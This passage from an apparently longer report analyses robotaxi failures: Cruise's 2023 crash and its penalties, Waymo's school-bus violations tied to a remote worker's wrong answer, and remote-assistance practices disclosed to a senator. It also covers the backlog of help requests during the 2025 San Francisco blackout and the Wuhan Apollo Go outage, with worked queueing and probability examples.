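Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude from the evidence that Cruise intended to mislead them. That finding rested mainly on company documents and employees' recollections. The firm did not interview the regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. A later criminal case weakens the finding further. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

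### The recall and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise's recall covered 950 copies of its driving software. The company's official filing, the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), describes an update to the system that detected collisions and chose the response. Cruise said the update would have kept the car still on 2 October. The report does not explain how the new software located a person after an impact, and it does not mention the map error.

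Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had called the crash an "edge case" when he and another executive decided against grounding the fleet on 3 October. But a large fleet can have such collisions often, even if they are rare per mile. If 950 cars each drove an assumed 30,000 miles a year, that rate would mean between about three such collisions a year and one every three and a half years.

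The fines were small for a company of this size. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licensed Cruise's paid rides, could have fined the company $1.5 million. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise had offered $75,000, and that June the commission approved a settlement of $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports. Including the criminal fine, the penalties totaled about $2.1 million.

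The effect on the business was far greater. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The company resumed testing with safety drivers in 2024 but never again carried the public without a driver. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and redirected the work towards driver assistance for private cars.

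### Santa Monica, 2026: stop first, move later

A Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 stayed in its lane until a remote worker directed it to move. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. with nobody aboard. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car in a queue on the opposite side of the road and crossed quickly between the stopped vehicles. The Waymo car braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

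A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

This was the safer order, but the Waymo car also faced an easier problem. It was daylight, and the girl was able to walk away, so the crash does not show how the software would have responded to somebody trapped underneath. An earlier incident gives reason to doubt that it would have responded safely. In late 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled away and crushed a cat that had been beneath it for several seconds, while a woman crouched beside the car trying to coax the animal out. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) recounts both incidents.

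Waymo said its car had slowed to less than 6 mph before hitting the girl, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the kinetic energy that the human-driven car would have had. The Robot Report called the comparison difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

The comparison also does not address whether 17 mph was a suitable initial speed. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school while children were arriving. The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. A car travelling at a steady 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so investigators need to know how fast the Waymo car was moving just before it reached the faster zone.

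Two federal agencies are investigating the crash. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) to examine the car's caution near the school, its adherence to speed limits and its response after the impact. NHTSA initially described the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, using video from the school and the car, placed her among vehicles queuing at a stop sign. In early September 2026, the NTSB's account was still preliminary and the agency had not determined a probable cause.

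## The Austin school bus, 2026: a remote worker's wrong answer

Eleven days before the Santa Monica crash, a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, gave a Waymo car in Austin a wrong answer that led it to drive past a school bus while the bus was loading. The car was empty and hit nobody.

### One question on East Oltorf Street

The bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. It was daylight and the road was dry. The bus's red lights were flashing, and both of its stop arms, the hinged signs that tell traffic to halt, were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. The NTSB gives this sequence:

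1. The Waymo car, coming the other way in the left eastbound through lane, is the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars pass the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sends remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passes the bus in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. The agent in Novi replies "No".
6. The Waymo car drives past the bus, and the car behind it follows.

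Humans were therefore driving five of the six vehicles that passed. They may have misled the agent, since traffic flowing past a bus usually means that its signals are off. This is only a guess, because the NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered no or described what it saw on the screen.

All of these findings are preliminary. When the NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026, it expected the work to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months. By late 2026 the agency had not published a final report or a probable cause.

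### Software errors and a human error

Waymo cars had been passing school buses in Austin for months, but the earlier cases that Waymo has explained had a different cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces them to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. A similar error had occurred in San Francisco, where a function meant to keep the road clear moved Cruise's car when it should have stayed still.

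The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued while the stop arm was out. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and corrected the software in every car between 5 and 17 November, before the company filed the recall on 10 December. The software no longer prioritizes getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for its signals.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by 24 November. The two figures are not directly comparable, because not every recorded incident leads to a citation.

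The incidents continued after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district told NHTSA of five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that cannot explain another incident on 1 December, reported in a Reuters story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January. The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

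On 12 January, the car stopped, as the correction intended, and stayed stopped until a remote worker told it that the bus's signals were not active. Changing the rule about blocking buses could not have prevented this, because the car drove on in response to the worker's answer. Nobody has published how many of the other incidents since November also began with a remote worker's answer.

Blad reports that Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that happened before the August software release must have had some other cause.

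On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents under review happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

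Waymo also says its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. In the statement CBS News quotes, its chief safety officer said that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so comparing them requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. Waymo has given only a national figure of "thousands" of encounters a week.

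### How a car asks for help

Seven companies described their remote assistance in replies to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in early 2026. His office published the letters together. The first is from the driverless-truck developer Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Most of the companies use a broadly similar process.

The car sends a request for remote help, typically because of an unusual road closure, an obstacle it cannot get around within its normal rules, or confusing traffic control at a pick-up point. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed but might benefit from more context. Nobody at Waymo watches a car continuously in case it needs help. The software assigns each request to an agent from a pool who is free and certified for that kind of question.

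The agent then receives a view of the scene. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, agents see the feed from the car's outside cameras and sensors, a description of the situation, and the car's proposed plan. They cannot see or hear inside the cabin. An agent who joins at this point has not watched the car approach and must work out the scene from what the car sends.

Depending on the request, an agent may answer a factual question (as in Austin), approve the car's plan, or suggest a different path. Motional gives the example of making two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. At Waymo, the simplest tasks include checking whether a car is clean or occupied.

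While the agent is thinking, the car keeps observing and can settle the question itself. Waymo says its cars do so before any answer arrives in the vast majority of cases. If the agent does answer, the car decides whether to act on it. If the connection fails or no answer comes, the vehicle should reach a safe state on its own. Aurora's lorries, for example, are meant to pull off the motorway. Motional can send staff to the car if nobody can solve the problem remotely.

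### Why the car accepted the answer

All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Their examples mostly concern possible collisions. Motional's car will not follow a suggested path if it detects an object there. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The Austin agent answered a question about what the car was looking at, rather than proposing a movement. The car acted on the answer that the signals were inactive, and its manoeuvre was illegal and dangerous even if nothing was blocking its lane. The law is meant to keep traffic still before a child steps out, when the road may look clear. The car could have rejected the answer only by giving its own reading of the lights and stop arms priority over the agent's.

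### What could have caught the error

The car should have needed stronger evidence to leave than to stay. If driving past a loading bus is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, then under the earlier rule for intervening, the car should keep waiting whenever the chance that the bus is loading is above 1 per cent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's sensor data imply a 90 per cent chance that the bus is loading, and that agents answer wrongly once in 100 times. Before the agent replies, the odds of loading are 9 to 1. A "no" multiplies those odds by 0.01 / 0.99, the ratio of how often agents say no when the bus is loading to how often they say it when it is not. The new odds are about 0.09 to 1, a probability of 8 per cent. That risk is still high enough that the car should stay where it is, even though the agent is right 99 times in 100.

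A second agent could check the answer, but should see something different, such as another camera's view or a few more seconds of video, because two people looking at the same poor picture are likely to make the same mistake. If the two agents' mistakes were independent, a second "no" would bring the probability below 0.1 per cent, and the car could safely leave. But if half of all wrong answers came from pictures that would mislead anybody, the probability after two "no" answers would still be about 4 per cent.

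The wording of the prompt may also have mattered, since it combined two questions. An agent could have meant "this is not a school bus" or "this is a school bus, but its signals are off". Asking separately whether the vehicle was a school bus, whether its lights were flashing and whether a stop arm was out would have given the car three answers to compare with its sensor data. The company could also prevent any single agent from releasing a car that still detects an extended stop arm.

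The extra wait need not be long, because a bus that is loading usually leaves soon. If the bus is parked, the agents have plenty of time to look again.

In November 2025 the school district had proposed a cruder solution, asking Waymo not to operate while school buses were running. The company refused. A car that was off the road at 7:55 on a Monday morning could not have passed the bus, regardless of any errors by its software or agents. Waymo would have lost hours of service every school day, which is hard to justify permanently but easier to justify until the company understood why the violations were continuing.

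### When the remote worker drives

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its cars. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. An operator may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Staff can also give the car smaller commands, such as to move a short distance forwards or backwards.

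Two of these interventions in Austin ended in crashes. In July 2025, an employee in one car asked for support because the car would not move forward. The remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek (2026). A separate Electrek article says the crash caused an injury that did not require a hospital stay. In January 2026, an employee in another car asked for help with navigation, and an operator took over and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

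Both cars were within Tesla's 10 mph limit when they crashed. The limit makes a collision milder but does little to help an operator who has misjudged the car's surroundings. At 9 mph, a car travels 6 metres before braking if its operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, then needs another metre to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. An operator who first notices a fence when it is 5 metres ahead will therefore hit it, even with a perfect connection.

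Tesla first disclosed details of the two crashes in May 2026, when it removed the redactions from its crash reports, according to Electrek. Senator Markey had asked each company to describe any crash in which remote assistance played a part. In its reply of 26 March, Tesla omitted that question, although both crashes had already happened, and said that answering some of his questions would reveal trade secrets. Electrek has since reported a third crash under remote control, in Houston. Nobody can say whether three crashes is a high rate without knowing how often Tesla's operators drive remotely.

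Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder. The car moves at 2 mph with the steering held at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Remote driving and remote assistance fail differently. In Tesla's crashes, a remote human steered and the car's software did not prevent the impact. In Austin, the car steered itself competently past the bus, but it was relying on false information from a remote worker.

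### How much delay matters

The picture a remote driver sees is already old when it arrives, and the driver's command takes more time to travel back to the car. With a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres during the round trip, and a car at 60 mph moves 8 metres. The car also moves while the remote driver reacts, which adds to these distances.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a 2019 conference paper by Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also states that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The 300-millisecond figure should not also serve as the limit for remote assistance, because a stationary car waiting for an answer does not need continuous steering.

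For remote assistance, the time a person takes to understand the scene matters more than the connection. Waymo says a request and its answer together take "a matter of seconds". In the takeover experiments, people already sitting in the car took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over, and a remote agent also has to work out where the car is and what the question means.

If an answer takes three seconds, a child walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.5 metres, more than the width of a traffic lane. An agent's view that was correct when the request arrived may be wrong by the time the car moves. Cutting the connection delay by a tenth of a second would hardly help, so the car has to check the scene again when it sets off.

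Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres. Senator Markey's office asks whether an outdated picture might explain the Austin error. That seems unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan and three cars had time to pass the bus after the Waymo car stopped. However, the delay on that connection is not public.

### What seven companies would and would not disclose

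Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to the companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of its remote agents worked in the Philippines. The table combines the company letters with the findings of Markey's office.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | US licence |
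| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | US licence |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | US licence, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | US licence |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | US licence held for at least three years |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | US licence, or a local one abroad |
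| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | US licence |

No federal rule limits connection delay, so the companies set their own limits. Several said a car would stop somewhere safe if its connection became too slow, but the senator's office points out that this assumes the car can get there without help.

Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes. Twelve hours is a long time to keep giving reliable answers, even though answering occasional requests is less draining than watching a road for a rare failure.

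The senator's office sees Waymo's overseas agents as a particular risk, because they may not know American road rules and their connections are slower. The first concern is reasonable, since agents have to know local rules such as the meaning of a school bus's signals. Waymo replies that all its agents hold driving licences and go through background checks, drug tests, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. It keeps more complex work, such as responding to collisions, in the United States. The Austin case does not support the criticism of overseas staff, because that agent worked in Michigan.

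None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. May Mobility called its figures confidential and said that comparisons between companies could mislead, because there is no standard way of counting. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by early 2026. These shares show that the reasons for the interactions changed, but do not reveal their frequency.

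Waymo's objection has an easy solution, and the senator's letter had already suggested it by asking what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan. That figure would leave out the requests that the cars resolved alone. It would also show how much an agent's accuracy matters. If a fleet acted on 10,000 answers a day, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce ten wrong decisions daily, while a fleet that acted on 100 would make one every ten days. (How many agents a fleet needs, and what happens when too many cars ask at once, became clear in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.)

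On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff and said he was preparing a bill. The bill would set standards for these workers' location, qualifications and acceptable delay, and would require companies to report on their operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Limits on location and delay would probably not have changed the answer from Novi. Reporting could help more if it included wrong answers as well as crashes, because the Austin error injured nobody and became public through the cameras on the bus.

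## The San Francisco blackout, 2025: too many calls for human help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars can cross a junction with dark signals, but some of them stopped to ask a human for confirmation first. They sent more requests than Waymo's remote staff could handle, so answers came too slowly and hundreds of cars were left waiting.

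### From noon to nightfall

Waymo gave the California Public Utilities Commission its timeline of the day in a filing that it at first resisted making in full. Waymo (2026) is the public version of that filing. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds text messages between the city's mayor and Waymo's chief executive.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
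| 12 noon | The first signals go dark; Waymo reports no notable trouble crossing them |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still carrying passengers |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
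| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive texts that "all locations are clear" |

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. A car that is unsure whether to go sends a request to remote assistance and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests came at once that they formed a backlog. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

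Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile-phone links between the cars and the remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo says instead that the cars' requests for help got through, but too many came at once.

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. California defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area during those hours, so each stopped about twice on average. Some accounts wrongly reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings would not show how often a dark signal stopped a car.

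In over 96 per cent of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. That figure is a poor measure of the disruption, because Waymo has not disclosed how long the cars stood still. If each stoppage lasted two minutes, the legal minimum, the total would be 53 hours.

Waymo at first withheld the number of stoppages as a trade secret, Axios reported in January 2026 in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo published the figure three weeks later.

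SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised the evidence from a hearing on 2 March 2026. It reported that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

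The head of the city's emergency department told the hearing that trouble with the cars began almost as soon as the power went out, but Waymo says it began at about 5 p.m. Both may be right, because a single blocked junction is a problem for a dispatcher long before it noticeably raises a company's average response time. Waymo's request logs could show when the trouble began, but they are not public.

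### How a queue forms

As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes the 70 as Waymo's entire remote assistance staff, but Waymo's figure counts only those on shift. Waymo has not published how many were working on the night of the blackout.

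The following example uses that staffing figure with several assumptions:

- All 70 agents answer questions about dark signals and do nothing else. In reality, they also serve other cities, and some of them handle crashes.
- Each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Waymo has given no figure more exact than "seconds".
- Requests arrive at a steady 200 a minute. This number is invented, because no company has disclosed how often its cars ask for help.
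- Agents answer in order of arrival, and no car settles its own question while it waits. On a normal day, Waymo says, cars usually do.

Each agent clears two requests a minute, so 70 agents clear 140. The backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. A car that asks for help at that point waits about 4.3 minutes (600 ÷ 140). Less than five minutes into the surge, the wait passes two minutes, the point at which California counts a stoppage.

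The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fell to 100 a minute at that point, the agents would need another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

Small changes in the time per request make a large difference:

| Time per request | Requests cleared a minute | Backlog after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 210 | None | Almost none |
| 30 s | 140 | 600 | 4.3 min |
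| 40 s | 105 | 950 | 9.0 min |
| 60 s | 70 | 1,300 | 18.6 min |

An agent looking at a crowded, unlit junction may well need 40 seconds to answer a request instead of 20, so a blackout can increase both the number of requests and the time each one takes.

But the last two rows cannot happen with 829 cars. If a stopped car requests help only once, the backlog can never exceed the number of cars, and cars in the queue don't send new requests. Suppose that 800 cars stay in the area and that each drives for 3.5 minutes after an answer before it needs help again. With no queue, each car requests help every 4 minutes, which gives the 200 requests a minute in the example. Once the agents are fully occupied, they release only 140 cars a minute, so each car requests help every 800 ÷ 140, or 5.7, minutes and is stopped for 2.2 of them. The backlog levels off at about 240 cars.

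That would be tolerable if the stopped cars were out of the way, but cars stopped in a traffic lane hold up everything behind them, including other robotaxis. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed this in images of the blackout and suggested that staff might have to free particular cars before others. Answering the third car in a line doesn't help while the first is still waiting, and the answer may be out of date by the time the first car moves. If a quarter of answers were wasted this way, the agents would release 105 cars a minute, and the average stop would lengthen from 2.2 minutes to 4.1.

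A better queue would put a car in the path of an ambulance first, then the car at the front of a jam, then the others. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a system for ranking operational problems by urgency, but gave no details showing whether it works this way.

### Why planning for the average fails

Seventy agents are plenty on an ordinary day. Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds, the agents could answer three or four requests per ride.

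Planning for the average works when cars run into trouble independently. Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 3 per cent chance of asking for help in any given minute. The cars will make an average of 90 requests a minute, and the number will fall between 71 and 109 in about 19 minutes out of 20. It will practically never reach 140. A company that studied months of such data would conclude that it had more staff than it needed.

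In a blackout, cars no longer need help independently of one another, because one cause affects many of them at once. Engineers call this a correlated failure. If the chance that a car sends a request for help rises to 25 per cent a minute for 800 cars in San Francisco and stays at 3 per cent for the other 2,200, the agents receive an average of 266 requests a minute, almost twice what they can handle.

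Fleet growth makes the problem worse. A larger fleet's demand for human help is normally steadier in proportion to its size, which tempts a company to employ fewer agents per car. But if a city has twice as many robotaxis during a blackout, the surge in requests is twice as large.

An event that leaves robotaxis needing human help can also disrupt that help. On 20 December, the outage hit Waymo's own facilities, congestion slowed its recovery crews, and the surge in requests tied up the hotline that firefighters were calling. During the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, a crowd of more than 100,000 on San Francisco's waterfront was enough to stall robotaxis again, although no traffic signals had failed. Some of the cars reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic and took three to four hours to remove some of the cars, according to CBS News' *San Francisco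 mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, sees the blackout as a preview of what could happen in an earthquake. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he says regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls in the same article for backup remote operations. These would have helped in December, but an earthquake could also bring down the phone network, and then even extra agents couldn't reach the cars.

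### What each remedy costs

Hiring more agents is the most direct remedy. Keeping up with 200 requests a minute would take 100 people instead of 70, and the extra 30 would be idle on most days. On-call staff cost less but start late. If 30 of them logged on after 15 minutes in the first example, 900 requests would already be waiting, and the bigger team would stop the backlog from growing but not shrink it. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said at the hearing that the company can raise the number of agents as demand changes. Its representatives could not say how many people it had added for emergencies.

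Waymo has focused on reducing requests for human help. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there are prepared for dark signals and can proceed without requesting help. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the company can send this information to the whole fleet. In the first example, eliminating 30 per cent of the requests would prevent the backlog. Marking a region costs almost nothing per car, so it also works for a larger fleet.

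The danger is that a car will cross a junction when it should have requested a check from an agent. Power may return to one street before Waymo updates its map, so that cross traffic has a green light while the car fails to detect a lit signal and treats the junction as a four-way stop. A police officer may be directing traffic, as happened at many junctions that night. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one unchecked crossing in 10,000 leads to a dangerous mistake, and that an agent would catch nine in ten of these. Checking all 7,000 crossings would then prevent about 0.6 dangerous mistakes. That benefit has to be weighed against a delayed ambulance and two blocked fire crews. On these figures the checks probably do more harm than good, but if mistakes were 20 times as common, the checks would prevent about 13, and the case for them would be strong. Waymo has the data to estimate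 the real rate but has not published it.

A fleet-wide command can clear the streets faster than agents can handle cars one by one. On 20 December, Waymo told its whole fleet to park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. It gave the command nearly six hours after the first signals failed and almost an hour after requests surged. Waymo told the hearing that it had waited because it wanted to get passengers to their destinations and because PG&E's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic. The company has since built an alarm that goes off when requests about dark signals surge.

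An alarm that is too sensitive would strand passengers over a minor power fault, while one that triggers too slowly would repeat December's delay. Any mistake in a central command would also affect every car that receives it. If hundreds of cars are told to pull over at once, a gridlocked city may not have enough safe places for them to stop.

Local manual control means that somebody walks up to the car and moves it. This needs no remote agent or network, provided the car lets that person take control, but it deals with only one car at a time. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and that emergency workers moved two. The city's emergency director described her colleagues as "default roadside assistance" for the company and recalled many more than two such cases. Waymo's count includes only the cases it knows about. Moving stalled cars takes firefighters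 away from fires, and a thief might learn to use a control that works for any firefighter. Speakers at the hearing also discussed having Waymo pay workers from firms such as the delivery company DoorDash to help stalled cars.

Reducing requests is the best of these remedies for a blackout, because the agents were giving much the same answer at one junction after another. Human judgement is more useful when each scene is unusual in a different way. But some future event will leave the cars needing help for a reason that nobody has marked on a map, so they also need something safe to do when no agent answers. On 20 December, Waymo's cars were designed to wait, but a car could instead turn right, go around the block or park after a minute without an answer.

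### Wuhan, 2026: at least 100 cars stop

Three months later, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving calls about them at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic officer's estimate of at least 100 cars. Some stood in fast lanes or on elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles running into the stopped cars.

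The doors opened, but getting out on an elevated road was dangerous. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong news report, describes a passenger named Lu whose car stopped between lanes of fast-moving lorries. The emergency button did not connect him to anyone. After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the hard shoulder, and he left only when police and company staff arrived at about 11 p.m.

The cause is still not officially established. Wuhan's police called it a "system failure" on preliminary evidence, and customer service told passengers there was a network problem. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary published in July, gives the most specific account. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a programmed stop in place. That fits the passengers' experience, but the commentary names no source. City officials had promised to publish their findings,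 and by early September Baidu had still not explained the fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the cloud explanation is correct, the two outages were different failures with a similar result. San Francisco's cars could reach human agents but had to queue for them, so more agents would have shortened the wait. In Wuhan, the connection itself failed, so more agents would not have helped. A fleet-wide command would not have worked either, because it would have used the same connection. Only the onboard software or a person at the roadside could have moved the cars.

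China's government reacted much more forcefully than California's. Apollo Go stopped taking passengers throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Early that month, the industry ministry and two other agencies told cities with driverless services to check their safety, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026). The government also suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, preventing companies from adding cars, starting new tests or entering another city. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported the end of the suspension on 23 July. Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan in early August, but not to the busy centre.

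A freeze on licences keeps a weakness from spreading while officials investigate, but it does not fix the cars already in service. The freeze also penalised Baidu's competitors for a fault they may not have shared. California did not freeze licences over the blackout. In August 2026, its Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's plan to expand across the Bay Area and into much of Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

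### Is waiting in traffic a safe stop?

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, thinks a car is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it pauses in moving traffic, where a human driver would not, to wait for remote assistance, because it then depends on a person to resolve the situation. He accepts the Level 4 label if the car keeps moving safely while it waits or reaches a minimal risk condition.

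For four years, Smith has urged SAE International to include a minimum standard for stops in its definition of a minimal risk condition. Without one, a manufacturer can describe almost any stationary car as safe.

Waymo does not seem to have answered Smith directly, but its filing supports a possible reply. Nearly all the stopped cars drove on without a human at the controls, and Waymo disputes that every stoppage under California's definition required outside help. It could argue that the cars were still driving, just very cautiously, and that pausing before a confusing junction is part of driving. After the Wuhan outage, an industry insider quoted by HK01 offered a more general defence, calling stopping in place a deliberate safety measure and saying that San Francisco requires this "minimal risk strategy" of Level 4 cars.

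Under J3016, a minimal risk condition can be a stop in the current lane, depending on the failure, the design domain and the conditions. But most of Waymo's cars had nothing wrong with them, and the fleet was crossing thousands of similar junctions. A long wait in the lane was therefore hard to justify as the safest available stop, even though the standard does not rule it out. It is less clear whether such waits affect the cars' automation level. The levels follow the manufacturer's design, so poor performance on one evening does not change a car from Level 4 to Level 3. Smith's argument has better support in the design itself, because a car that requested help waited for as long as the human took to reply.

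A minimum standard could also cause harm if it required cars to always leave the lane, because it would encourage the kind of pullover that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. A sensible version would let a car stay where it is when moving could hurt somebody, and otherwise give it a limited time to clear the road.

China has moved some way towards Smith's position. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) describes the draft of the country's mandatory standard that officials completed on 16 June. The draft allows remote assistance but does not let a system depend on it for the driving task, and it requires the car to stop safely by itself if the connection fails. Much depends on what inspectors accept as a safe stop. The cars in Wuhan apparently stopped by themselves when they lost their connection, and some stopped in the fast lane.

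## Waymo on California freeways, 2026: orders from police and regulators

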